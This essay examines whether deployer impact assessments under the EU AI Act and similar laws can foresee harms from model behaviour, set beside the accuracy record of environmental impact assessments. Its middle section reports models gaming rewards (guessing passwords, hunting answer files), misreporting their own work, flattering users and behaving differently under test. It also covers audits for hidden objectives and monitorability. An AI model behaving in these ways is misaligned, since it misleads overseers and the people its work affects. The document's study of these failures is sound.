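# Can Deployer Impact Assessments Catch Risks Rooted in Model Behavior?

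## What is a deployer impact assessment, and who has to make one?

A deployer impact assessment is a written forecast that an organisation makes before it starts using an AI system. The organisation describes what it will use the system for, whom that use could harm and how, and what it plans to do about the harm. Lawmakers borrowed the idea from environmental law, which has required US federal agencies since 1970 to write similar forecasts for projects such as dams and highways. The European Union included a version in the AI Act it adopted in 2024. Colorado also passed a requirement for these assessments, but dropped it before anyone had to comply.

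The organisation making the forecast usually did not build the system. A hospital, a bank or a welfare office buys its AI from a company that may have bought the most important component from somebody else. The organisation is well placed to foresee harm from the way it uses the tool, but it is much less clear that it could foresee harm from the way the AI model itself acts.

### Developers and deployers

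EU law gives providers and deployers of AI systems separate duties. *Article 27*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the AI Act's rule on these assessments, includes definitions of both. A provider, more commonly called a developer, is a body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use.

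In a hypothetical but ordinary arrangement, a public agency that pays housing support and receives 50,000 applications a year buys a screening assistant from a software vendor. The assistant reads each application with its attached payslips and leases, summarizes it, and marks the claim as likely eligible, likely ineligible or unclear. A caseworker then decides. The vendor rents the assistant's language model from an AI company rather than training its own, and has added instructions, a document store and a screen for the caseworkers.

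In this example, the vendor and the AI company are both developers, and the agency is the deployer. The agency knows its applicants, its caseworkers and the benefit rules, but it knows the assistant mainly from the vendor's documents and what appears on the screen.

An organization can be both a deployer and a provider. If the agency had commissioned the assistant and put it into service under its own name, it would also be a provider under the Act's definition. It would then have a developer's duties as well as a deployer's, even if it had not written any of the code.

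### Where the method comes from

The US Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in 1969, and President Nixon signed it on 1 January 1970. Most of the statute declares general goals. Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist who advised the Senate on the bill, argued that a declaration would change little unless something forced agencies to act on it. To force them to act, the statute required the responsible agency to write a "detailed statement" of the likely effects and the alternatives before any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment. That document is the environmental impact statement (EIS), and the process that produces it is the environmental impact assessment (EIA). The European Community adopted its own EIA directive in 1985, and most countries now have some form of the procedure.

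Practice differs from country to country, but the textbook stages are these:

1. Screening: the authority decides whether a project needs a full assessment, a shorter one or none.
2. Scoping: the assessor settles which effects, places and alternatives to study.
3. Prediction: specialists estimate what the project will do, for instance how far the noise of a new road will carry.
4. Significance finding: the assessor judges whether each predicted effect is serious enough to matter for the decision.
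5. Mitigation: the agency or the builder promises measures to prevent or reduce the harm.
6. Decision: the authority approves, changes or refuses the project with the assessment in front of it.
7. Follow-up: somebody monitors the finished project and compares what happened with what the assessor predicted.

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that NEPA prohibits uninformed decisions but does not require an agency to choose the greener option. An agency that has properly studied a harm may still cause it. The method therefore rests on the assumption that people will avoid a harm more often if they have to write it down in advance.

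AI impact assessments also derive from human rights practice. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, an advice note for researchers with EU funding, traces a line from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to the AI Act. The note's method starts with planning, scoping and risk identification, then moves to risk analysis and management. These steps closely resemble those of an environmental impact assessment.

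### What Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires

The Article 27 version is the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The rights in question are those in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including non-discrimination, data protection and the right to an effective remedy.

The duty applies only to some deployers of the "high-risk" systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include tools for hiring, policing, education and public benefits. It covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* prints the article beside a recital (one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles) that gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of such services. Article 27 also covers anyone, public or private, who uses AI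 to score people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. It exempts systems for critical infrastructure. A private employer that doesn't provide public services does not have to make a FRIA when it screens job applicants with a high-risk system.

The housing agency is covered because it is a public body and Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. However, a developer may treat a listed system as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk of harm, documents this judgement and registers the system. The deployer then has no duty to make an assessment, so part of the screening stage is left to the developer. This exception does not apply to systems that profile individuals, and an assistant that sorts people by their income and housing situation very probably does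 so.

Once covered, the agency has to write down six things before it first uses the assistant.

| Article 27(1) | What the housing agency might write | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The process in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose | The assistant sorts housing-support claims before a caseworker reads them | The agency's own procedures, within a purpose that the developer defines |
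| (b) How long and how often it will use the system | Every working day for three years, on about 50,000 claims a year | The agency's own plans |
| (c) The groups of people whom the use is likely to affect | All applicants, and especially those with irregular income or little command of the language | The agency's knowledge of its caseload |
| (d) The specific risks of harm to those groups | The assistant wrongly marks a claim as ineligible and the family loses its home | The agency's judgement, taking into account the developer's information |
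| (e) How it will carry out human oversight | A caseworker reads in full every claim marked ineligible | The developer's instructions for use |
| (f) What it will do if the harm happens, including governance and complaints | An appeals desk, and a named manager who can switch the assistant off | The agency's own arrangements |

Three of the six items rely on the developer's documents. The Act defines the "intended purpose" in (a) as the developer's, as set out in the instructions for use, the technical documentation and the sales material. The oversight in (e) follows the instructions for use. In (d), the item that matters most for faults in the model, the deployer identifies harms "taking into account the information given by the provider".

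The agency may go beyond that information. The recital on the FRIA says the relevant material is not limited to what the developer supplies, and it suggests that deployers could involve independent experts, civil society groups and representatives of the people affected. This is optional, and Article 27 does not require the agency to run the assistant on even one old application before it goes live. An agency that reads the vendor's manual, thinks carefully about its applicants and fills in the six items has met the terms of paragraph 1.

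There is a decent argument for this arrangement. According to another recital, the deployer knows better than the developer how the system is used day to day and whom it affects, so it may notice serious risks that nobody foresaw during development. The housing agency may know that many of its applicants work for cash and prove their income with handwritten letters, or that people it turns down once rarely apply again. A vendor that tested its product on payslips would know neither fact, and a purely technical review of the model would miss both, though they strongly affect how much harm a wrong mark does.

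The Act deals with the model's own behaviour elsewhere, mostly in the requirements that a developer must meet before it sells a high-risk system. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, lists the risks that those requirements address: bias, "unpredictable model behaviour", poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack, and lack of transparency. The law therefore makes the developer responsible for the system and the deployer responsible for the setting, and the deployer learns about the system from the developer's documentation. If the developer does not know about a fault, or describes it vaguely, the agency's section (d) will probably be wrong about it as well.

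Paragraph 2 of the article allows a deployer in "similar cases" to rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment that the developer has already carried out. This is a sensible way to avoid duplicate work, since a small municipality has little to gain from repeating a large one's assessment of the same product and the same sort of applicants. But it also means that the agency's assessment could consist largely of the vendor's opinion of its own product. The same paragraph requires the deployer to update the document when it considers that one of the six items has changed.

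The agency then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products under the Act, and sends it the completed form. The authority can exempt deployers from this step in some exceptional cases. Article 27 doesn't require the authority's approval or set a waiting period, so the agency can switch the assistant on once it has completed and sent the form. Like the seven-stage EIA, the FRIA includes scoping, prediction and mitigation, but it has no separate finding of significance, and the deployer makes the decision alone. There is also no public comment period, as there is for a draft EIS, although public bodies must enter a summary of their findings in an EU database.

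### When the duty starts

Nobody has yet had to make a FRIA. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744 (usually called the Digital Omnibus), moved the obligations for Annex III systems, including the FRIA, to 2 December 2027. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its recitals attribute the postponement to the lateness of both the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules.

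The housing agency's deadline could be even later. A grace period covers systems already on the market, and under the amended rules it applies by type and model. If the vendor lawfully sold a single copy of the assistant in the EU before the cut-off, later copies of the same design are also covered until the design changes significantly. However, developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If a product was first sold in 2027 and an agency buys it in 2028, the agency may not need a FRIA until August 2030.

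The Omnibus also changed how the FRIA fits with the data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. Under the original text, the FRIA had to "complement" the privacy assessment wherever the two overlapped. Now the deployer may cross-refer to the relevant parts of the privacy assessment or copy them into the FRIA. This saves duplicate work, but it also makes it easier to fill a FRIA with text about data handling rather than about whether the model's answers are correct.

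The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft questionnaire for the assessment on 16 November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), and so the six items in the table. An accompanying draft notice covers which deployers must do an assessment, when they must do it, and how their duty relates to the developer's obligations. The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and an online tool will help them fill it in.

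In a form that follows the six items, the one obvious place for questions about the model is item (d), where the law directs the deployer to the developer's information. The wording of the final questions will matter a good deal, because a deployer could answer "what accuracy does the provider report?" from the manual but would have to run tests to answer "how often was the system wrong on your own past cases?"

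Many deployers will need the guidance. The Agency for Fundamental Rights found in December 2025 that many people in the field do not know how to assess or mitigate these risks systematically, according to a summary by the EU's asylum agency, EUAA (2025). The agency interviewed developers, deployers and experts for the research. Mantelero (2024) proposed elements for a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, more than two years before the official draft appeared.

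### Colorado's repeal, and the duties already in force

Colorado nearly became the first US state with a general duty of this kind. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that play a substantial part in "consequential" decisions, including those about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and essential government services. Deployers, except some small ones, would have had to complete an impact assessment and repeat it at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification.

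The required contents overlapped with Article 27 but covered the system itself in more detail. A deployer had to describe the system's input data, outputs and known limitations, the metrics it used to evaluate performance, and its plans for monitoring after launch. The required harm analysis was narrower than Article 27's, covering only algorithmic discrimination. A model that misread everyone's payslips equally often would have been mostly outside that analysis, though the performance metrics might have revealed the errors.

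These requirements never took effect. The legislature first delayed the start date from February to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which removed the deployer assessments. Colorado's original statute shows what one legislature thought such assessments should contain, but the state has no record of how they work in practice.

Of the related duties already in force, the broadest is Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. An organisation must assess any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people. This specifically includes automated evaluation that leads to decisions with legal effects. The housing agency would almost certainly have to make such an assessment today. It would have to describe the processing, justify it as necessary and proportionate, assess the risks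 to applicants and set out safeguards. If a high risk remained, it would have to consult the data protection authority before starting, and the authority could stop the processing. Article 27 has no comparable decision stage. Article 35 also leaves organisations more freedom over the form of the assessment. EU data protection authorities have published a draft template, but its use is voluntary and organisations may keep their own method, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*.

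California's privacy regulations have required risk assessments since 1 January 2026, including for automated tools that make significant decisions about people. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that was already under way. The rules apply to private businesses, so they would not cover a Californian housing agency. Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, companies that offer products or services using high-impact AI should try to assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand, but they are not required to do so. Canada's federal government has had its own questionnaire for automated decisions for several years.

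US federal agencies work under an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, which gave them a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. This category includes AI used in decisions about access to government services. The required practices include an impact assessment and testing before deployment. The memorandum also directly addresses the housing agency's problem. An agency that cannot access the source code, the model or the data must test the system another way, for example by sending it queries and studying the answers.

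## Which risks come from the model itself, and how much of it can a deployer see?

An AI system can harm people because of what an organisation uses it for, the setting it is used in, or how the model itself behaves. The housing agency could face all three.

The assistant is meant to automate the sorting of claims for housing support. Even if it made no errors, some people would lose out, such as a tenant whose situation technically breaks a rule but whom an experienced caseworker would have found a way to help. Whether an agency should turn people away like this is a question of housing policy, which the agency understands far better than an AI company does.

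The setting is everything around the model. The agency's scanner may blur payslips, its income records may be four months old, and caseworkers with sixty claims a day may stop opening the files and accept the assistant's mark. A manager can find these problems by checking the records and sitting with the staff for a few afternoons.

In another claim, the scan is sharp and the file is up to date, but the assistant's summary gives a monthly rent that appears nowhere in the lease. Nobody at the agency could have predicted this from its procedures, its caseload or the benefit rules. The cause is how an AI company trained the model, perhaps together with instructions the vendor added, and the agency had no part in either.

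In practice, the sources of risk combine. A family loses its home over a false rent figure only if a caseworker lets the figure through, so the agency can limit the damage without knowing what caused the error. This is probably the best argument for giving deployers the job of assessing risk. But to choose the right safeguard, the agency needs some idea of how the model fails. If caseworkers read in full every claim marked ineligible, they will catch many false refusals but miss false approvals, which can leave a tenant in debt when the agency reclaims the money a year later.

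### Unreliable and misaligned behavior

Some model faults are unreliable behavior, meaning errors or inconsistency in doing the intended task. Others are misaligned behavior, meaning a pattern of actions directed at something other than what the developer or user intended, whether or not the model wants anything.

Developers document both in system cards, the testing reports they publish with new models. Most of the examples here come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

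Fabrication is the most familiar kind of unreliable behavior. In one internal session at Anthropic, the model was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It made up a message of praise ("well done Claude!") from a user with an invented name, and reset the counter. Anthropic found erratic behavior of this sort in fewer than 0.001% of the outputs it monitored. At that rate the housing agency would see less than one case a year in 50,000 claims, but a rate from Anthropic's internal work is very weak evidence of how reliably the model would handle payslips and leases.

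Accuracy can also differ between groups of people. The card warns that output quality varies by language, which matters to an agency whose applicants attach letters in Romanian or Tigrinya. Small changes in wording can shift results too. Anthropic had the model grade transcripts of bad conduct by AI systems, changing only the line that named the system responsible. The grades were 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when that line named Claude. Even a shift that small could change the outcome of some claims if a tool ranks thousands of them near a cut-off.

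The best-known case of flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew it within days in April 2025 because it praised and agreed with users far too readily. At the housing agency, the danger would be that a caseworker types that a claim looks fraudulent and the model agrees without checking the file.

Models can also engage in reward hacking, which means finding a way to score well on a task without doing what the task was for. Some of Anthropic's training tasks opened on a login screen and supplied no password, and the scoring accidentally rewarded guessing one. When the company tested for this behavior on tasks without the flaw, every production Claude model tried to get credentials in every run. In other unfamiliar computer tasks, the new model engaged in reward hacking in about 15% of runs, for example by searching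 for files that contained the answers.

Anthropic also caught the model misreporting its own work. In a chat where it could not run code, an early version wrote two strategies for a computer game's opponent and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into English, and the translation described the passage as an invented account of an experiment.

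Without that tool, the sentence about the game would look like an ordinary fabrication. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes the same difficulty in the company's own audits, where researchers want to know whether a model made an honest mistake or recognized the harm and went ahead. The difference matters for forecasting because an agency can estimate a steady rate of misreading from a sample of claims, while misaligned behavior may depend on what the instructions reward or whether anyone seems to be checking. Some models also act differently when they detect a test, so a clean sample is weaker evidence that misaligned behavior won't occur in use. For an assistant that only reads and summarizes, unreliable behavior is likely to cause more harm than misaligned behavior. Misaligned behavior would account for a larger share of the harm if the vendor lets the assistant send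 letters, close files or work towards a target for clearing the backlog.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) details how an examiner's access limits what they can find. The table follows the paper's access levels, with separate rows for probabilities and fine-tuning.

| What the examiner has | What it adds | Does the housing agency have it? |
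|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | Error rates on the cases tried, and proof that a fault exists if a test happens to trigger it | Yes, through the vendor's screen |
| Outputs with probabilities (one form of "grey-box") | How close the model came to a different answer, and faster searches for inputs that break it | Usually not |
| Fine-tuning, meaning further training on the examiner's own examples | Whether abilities that the developer suppressed can return | Usually not, though some developers sell it as a service |
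| Weights and internal activity ("white-box") | What information the model represents, stronger attacks, and clues to why it failed | Only if the model is openly published |
| Training data and records ("outside-the-box") | Where a fault came from, and what the developer has already tested | Only what the developer publishes |

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. If "ineligible" had a probability of 51% and "eligible" 49%, the caseworker would see the same word as if the split had been 99 to 1. An examiner with access to the probabilities could send the close calls to a person.

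Sources define the levels of model access differently. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as part of white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists it as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes the typical business deploying someone else's model as having grey-box access, because it holds usage logs, prompts, document stores and records of tool calls. Such a business still lacks the weights and the training data. An assessment described as having "grey-box access" may therefore involve no view of the model's internals.

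The housing agency can see less than that business, since the vendor probably keeps the logs and writes the standing instructions. If a summary contains a false rent figure, the agency can't easily tell whether the language model, the instructions or the document store caused it. The vendor could investigate further, but it is itself a customer of the model's developer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it did not disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or methods, according to deeplearning.ai's *Behold Mythos!* Even professional evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill for access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes that access as often limited to sending queries.

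Openly published models are the exception. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of models whose details are at least partly open. A vendor that builds on one of these can get the weights and could let a specialist examine them.

### Does an examiner need to see inside?

Casper and colleagues' central point is that no finite number of queries can show that a model is free of a fault, unless the examiner makes further assumptions, though queries can show that a fault exists. There are too many possible inputs to test, so examiners choose the ones that seem relevant and miss the strange ones. Their example is a chatbot that might flatter users by matching their politics. An examiner who sees only outputs can try many conversations and find nothing. An examiner with access to the internals can check whether the model represents the user's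 politics at all. Finding no trace of this would be much stronger evidence that the model won't tailor its answers to the user's politics.

Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms, rejected most of this in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). Her audits use all the historical data she can get on how a system treated actual people, so she doesn't need to guess which inputs are relevant. She argues that an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, and the engineers' job is to find out why. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she doesn't care how it reasons. Cen and Alur take a middle position in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They argue that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the system, and that querying has the advantage of showing how the system would really behave.

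O'Neil's argument suits deployers because they have outcome records. It is weaker for an assessment made before the assistant is first used, when there are no outcomes yet, and for faults too rare to show up in the records.

More recent experiments suggest that how much a deployer can see depends on the fault. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much access each had. In one task the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups on average. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error by 4 to 10 percentage points for all but the smallest auditors, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3. The models in that task were simple classifiers with five inputs, so the figures won't carry over to a language model, but the explanation probably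 will, which is that an auditor can measure a gap in average outcomes from the outcomes themselves if there are enough of them.

The results were different for lies. Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on four large language models, scoring auditors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. An auditor trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to the models' internals scored 0.90 on average, while one trained on only 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer scored 0.92. But even auditors with full access and all the data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on, so access helped mainly with kinds the auditor had already seen.

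Two other results support Casper and colleagues. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. The teams with access to the weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the one team that could only send queries did not. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a method using a model's internals often found substantial bias where tests on outputs showed little. This needn't contradict the finding on group gaps, because a model can treat two groups alike on the cases tested and still rely on a trait that would matter in other cases.

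Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence on the other side in *AuditBench*. They planted one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit it. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses. It identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best tool, which did not use the model's internals. The tools that did use internals performed worse than this one, partly because the investigator struggled to turn their output into a correct guess.

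Deployers of a hosted model often can't use the three best tools, which had the model continue raw text, write the user's next message, or complete a reply whose opening words the investigator had chosen. According to Anthropic's card, the last of these has not been generally available to outside users since Claude Opus 4.6. The figure closer to a deployer's position is therefore 35.5%, but that investigator knew there was something to find and could write the model's standing instructions, and the housing agency has neither advantage.

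### What developers don't know

Full access would still leave much unexplained. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) notes that a model with a billion parameters, small by current standards, contains about 16 billion bits, while a person reading day and night gets through about 4 billion a year. After four years, that person would have read every number and would understand no better why the model misreads leases. Anthropic's interpretability team, which works to explain what happens inside models, once compared the situation to flying 747s with the Wright brothers' understanding of aviation, a remark that opens *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026).

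The case of the invented game results shows that the tools have improved. But Anthropic applied the tool in that case to transcripts its monitoring had already flagged, so it helped explain a known failure, which is very different from predicting a new one.

Prediction depends mostly on tests of behavior, and Anthropic acknowledges their limits in its card. Its main audit ran about 4,100 investigations, mostly in English, with thin coverage of very long tasks and of several AI systems working together. Outside evaluators, rather than these internal tests, caught several recent incidents. The company found the password-guessing problem only after training had begun, because it had checked the tasks with older models that weren't capable enough to find the loopholes. It also says some behaviors are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterize well, which it calls an inherent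 limitation of the method.

Anthropic has also tested its audit on three models that openly sabotaged their users' work and two harmless ones. A human auditor working with AI tools told them apart, but the automated auditor working alone flagged only one of the three sabotaging models. This is reassuring about human auditors' ability to catch crude sabotage, but less so about audits that increasingly rely on automation. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique from June 2026, adds that the AI evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they judge, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to the later card, where Claude Mythos 5 was both an investigator and the judge.

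OpenAI's record is also mixed, and it shows that a developer can improve a model's behavior while losing some of its ability to check that behavior. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as the previous model in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

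Some of the information the agency lacks is in the developer's files, such as test results by language or the conditions under which reward hacking appeared, and better disclosure could supply it. The developer doesn't have the rest either, because the science doesn't exist to work out from a model's weights how often the assistant will, for example, invent a rent figure when it reads a handwritten Romanian lease. Someone would have to measure that, and the agency has the leases needed to do it.

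## How accurate were the predictions in environmental impact assessments?

There are no FRIA forecasts to check yet, but a few researchers have compared the forecasts in old environmental statements with what actually happened. They found that assessors seldom missed a kind of harm entirely but often misjudged its size. They couldn't check many of the forecasts because the wording was too vague or nobody had taken the measurements.

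### How a prediction audit works

In a prediction audit, a researcher compares the forecasts in an EIS with what happened after construction. The researcher first lists every forecast in the statement. For example, the EIS for a new quarry might contain three: the quarry will add 200 lorries a day to the village road by its second year, the water in nearby wells will fall by no more than half a metre, and dust "may cause some nuisance".

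The auditor then keeps the forecasts that can be tested. The lorry forecast is easy to check if the council counts traffic. The forecast about the wells is just as precise, but the auditor can use it only if somebody measured the water before the quarry opened and again afterwards. The dust forecast can't be proved wrong, because it fits any amount of dust in the village. Said's *Precision of Impact Identification in Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Reports* lists what a testable forecast has to specify: what will change, by how much, in which unit, where, over what period and with what probability.

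The auditor next compares each remaining forecast with the measurements and decides how close it must be to count as accurate. Glasson and a team at Oxford Brookes University, who audited the construction of the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station in England, counted a numerical forecast as accurate if the measured value was within 10% of it. Other auditors have used looser grades such as "nearly accurate", and few have stated their exact cutoffs, so accuracy rates from different audits are hard to compare.

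A thorough auditor also lists the impacts that occurred and looks for each one in the EIS, which is the only way to find those the assessors failed to foresee.

### The main audits

In the United States, Culhane and colleagues checked 239 forecasts from 29 environmental impact statements, chosen to be representative. They rated relatively few forecasts as inaccurate and found even fewer unanticipated impacts. But only 30% of the impacts were clearly close to the forecast, and almost as many forecasts passed mainly because they were so vague. A forecast of "some effect" on local fishing, for example, would pass with almost any outcome, so the low number of inaccurate forecasts makes the statements look more accurate than they were.

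Ralf Buckley's national audit in Australia, published in 1991, found that quantified, testable predictions were 44% accurate on average, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Buckley scored each prediction by how close the forecast number came to the measured one, in effect dividing the smaller by the larger, so the 44% is not the share of predictions that were right. If an environmental impact statement forecasts 50 tonnes of sediment a year in a river, the prediction scores 50% whether the river carries 100 tonnes or 25.

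Buckley's 44% is an average accuracy, so it can't be turned into a count of correct forecasts. An assessor would average 44% by missing every number by a factor of about 2.3, or by getting 44 forecasts in 100 exactly right and being extremely far off on the rest. *Who's assessing the assessments*, an article in the trade magazine Canadian Consulting Engineer, reports that Buckley found the predictions less than 50% accurate, which a reader could easily take to mean that more than half were wrong.

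Buckley also found that predictions averaged 33% accuracy where the harm turned out worse than forecast, against 53% where it was as forecast or milder. When Australian assessors underestimated harm, they tended to miss by a factor of about three rather than two. Part of this gap comes from the grouping, since any forecasts that were exactly right fall into the second group and raise its average. The two averages also don't show that underestimates were more common than overestimates. British audits from around 2000 suggested that assessors there tended to overestimate the size of impacts, so the evidence that assessors generally underestimate harm is weak.

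In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000), Wood, Dipper and Jones studied 28 UK projects that had received planning permission. They visited the sites, interviewed people, read the documents and extracted 865 predictions.

| Result | Predictions | Share of those they could audit | Share of all 865 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate or nearly accurate | 383 | 79% | 44% |
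| Inaccurate | 105 | 21% | 12% |
| Not auditable | 377 | – | 44% |

The 79% accuracy rate covers only the 488 predictions that the researchers could check. Predictions shown to be accurate make up 44% of all those the assessors made. The true rate could be anywhere from 44%, if the other 377 predictions were all wrong, to 88%, if they were all right, and the audit doesn't show where in that range it lies.

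Wood and colleagues counted the predictions that proved accurate, while Buckley averaged how close the predicted numbers came to the actual ones, so the two 44% figures match only by coincidence. The share of British predictions that nobody could audit is also 44%, again by coincidence.

Wood and colleagues found only six impacts that the statements hadn't predicted. This is probably the most encouraging finding in the record for anyone who wants to use written forecasts to prevent harm, but the number depends on how hard an auditor looks and on what counts as a separate impact. Morrison-Saunders (1996), in *EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance*, listed 75 impacts from just six projects in Western Australia and traced each one back to the assessment. The assessors had predicted 57% of them accurately and 29% inaccurately, and the remaining 14%, about ten impacts,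 were unexpected.

### What an accuracy rate leaves out

An audit can test only precise forecasts, and these may not be typical. If assessors gave numbers when they were confident and used words like "may" and "some" when they weren't, the audited forecasts would be more accurate than the rest, and the 79% would overstate assessors' overall accuracy. Testable forecasts also often concern minor impacts, while impact statements describe the major ones only in words. Morrison-Saunders points out that an assessor could correctly predict several small, reversible effects, miss a single irreversible one and still get a high score.

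A shortage of measurements also makes accuracy hard to judge. *Environmental auditing* (Bailey, Hobbs and Saunders, 1992), a study of artificial waterways in Western Australia, found that 22% of the testable predictions were inaccurate and described the results as encouraging, but many other predictions couldn't be checked because monitoring data were missing. Earthworks' *The reliability of predictions in Environmental Impact Statements*, which covers water pollution from US mines, reported no known earlier attempt anywhere to compare predicted and actual water quality systematically. Where data do exist, the company running the project has usually collected them, so outsiders have reason to wonder whether bad readings were reported.

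Scarce measurements also make it harder for assessors to improve. *Environmental impact assessment* (1991), a paper on rivers and coasts, observes that scientists usually have to predict impacts without testing their predictions afterwards. Canadian Consulting Engineer contrasts this with weather forecasting, where forecasters soon learn whether they were right. A fisheries specialist who predicts a dam's effect on a salmon run may have moved to another firm by the time the dam is finished, and may never learn what happened to the salmon.

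Accuracy rates can also make assessments look worse than they are. If an EIS warns that a factory will pollute a stream and the owner responds by installing a filter, the prediction counts as wrong even though it helped prevent the pollution. In Morrison-Saunders's six projects, 150 of the 340 predictions had no corresponding impact. In about a third of those cases, someone had taken action that prevented the impact.

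A wrong prediction can still be useful if it leads managers to monitor the impact. One of the six projects was a seven-metre-high dam on a seasonal brook that lampreys climb to spawn. The assessors predicted that the fish would get past the dam by travelling overland, and the plan was to keep suitable vegetation beside it. Because of the assessment, managers were watching the lampreys and saw that they couldn't get past. They smoothed the wall's sharp corners, filled its cracks and put up mesh to guide the fish, and later monitoring showed that this worked. Across the six projects, managers responded to 28 of the 31 impacts that needed a response. The assessors had predicted 18 of those 28 wrongly or not at all.

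Because of examples like this, some specialists think researchers have paid too much attention to accuracy. *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EA* argues that checking predictions puts what people expected ahead of what they wanted. A town may care more about whether its river stays clean than whether a consultant predicted the zinc concentration correctly. This is a fair point about managing a river, but it is less persuasive when an authority has to decide on a project beforehand, because it then has only the forecast.

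### Has accuracy improved?

Recent audits are too few and too different from the older ones to show a trend. The Hinkley Point C audit, carried out in 2018 and 2019, covered the first two and a half years of main construction. Forecasts about jobs, traffic, health and community safety were mostly accurate. More than 90% of the workers used the park-and-ride scheme, though some unexpectedly left their cars in nearby villages. The housing forecasts were less accurate, because incoming workers clustered in Bridgwater and rented privately more often than predicted. Glasson's team could not grade the forecasts for environmental health and the natural environment because there was too little public monitoring data.

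The results were much worse for three coal mines in British Columbia, Canada, all in critical habitat for endangered caribou. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) audited their economic forecasts and found that the mines produced 59% of the predicted jobs and 34% of the predicted corporate tax revenue. Three mines can't represent assessments in general, and the accuracy of a jobs forecast depends on coal prices as well as on the assessor's skill. Still, the error matters because regulators had weighed the forecast benefits against the harm to the caribou.

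*Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand (EIANZ), describes the evidence as a handful of studies with mixed results. Assessors rarely miss an impact completely, but they often overestimate or underestimate impacts. EIANZ adds that better models and more data can reduce these errors only so far, because natural and social systems are complex and keep changing. It also says that reports tend not to mention uncertainty, partly because their writers want to appear confident and avoid challenge.

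### How much of this applies to a model's behavior?

Environmental assessors could walk the site, sample the river, and predict noise with formulas that engineers had tested on earlier roads. The housing agency cannot directly inspect the model behind its screening assistant, and it has no comparable formulas for predicting the model's behavior.

Environmental assessors were also at a disadvantage, because they had to forecast without a trial run. They couldn't test a dam's effect on fish before it was built, whereas the agency could run the assistant on a few hundred old claims before launch and count the mistakes. Deployers therefore won't necessarily do worse than the British 79% or the Australian 44%.

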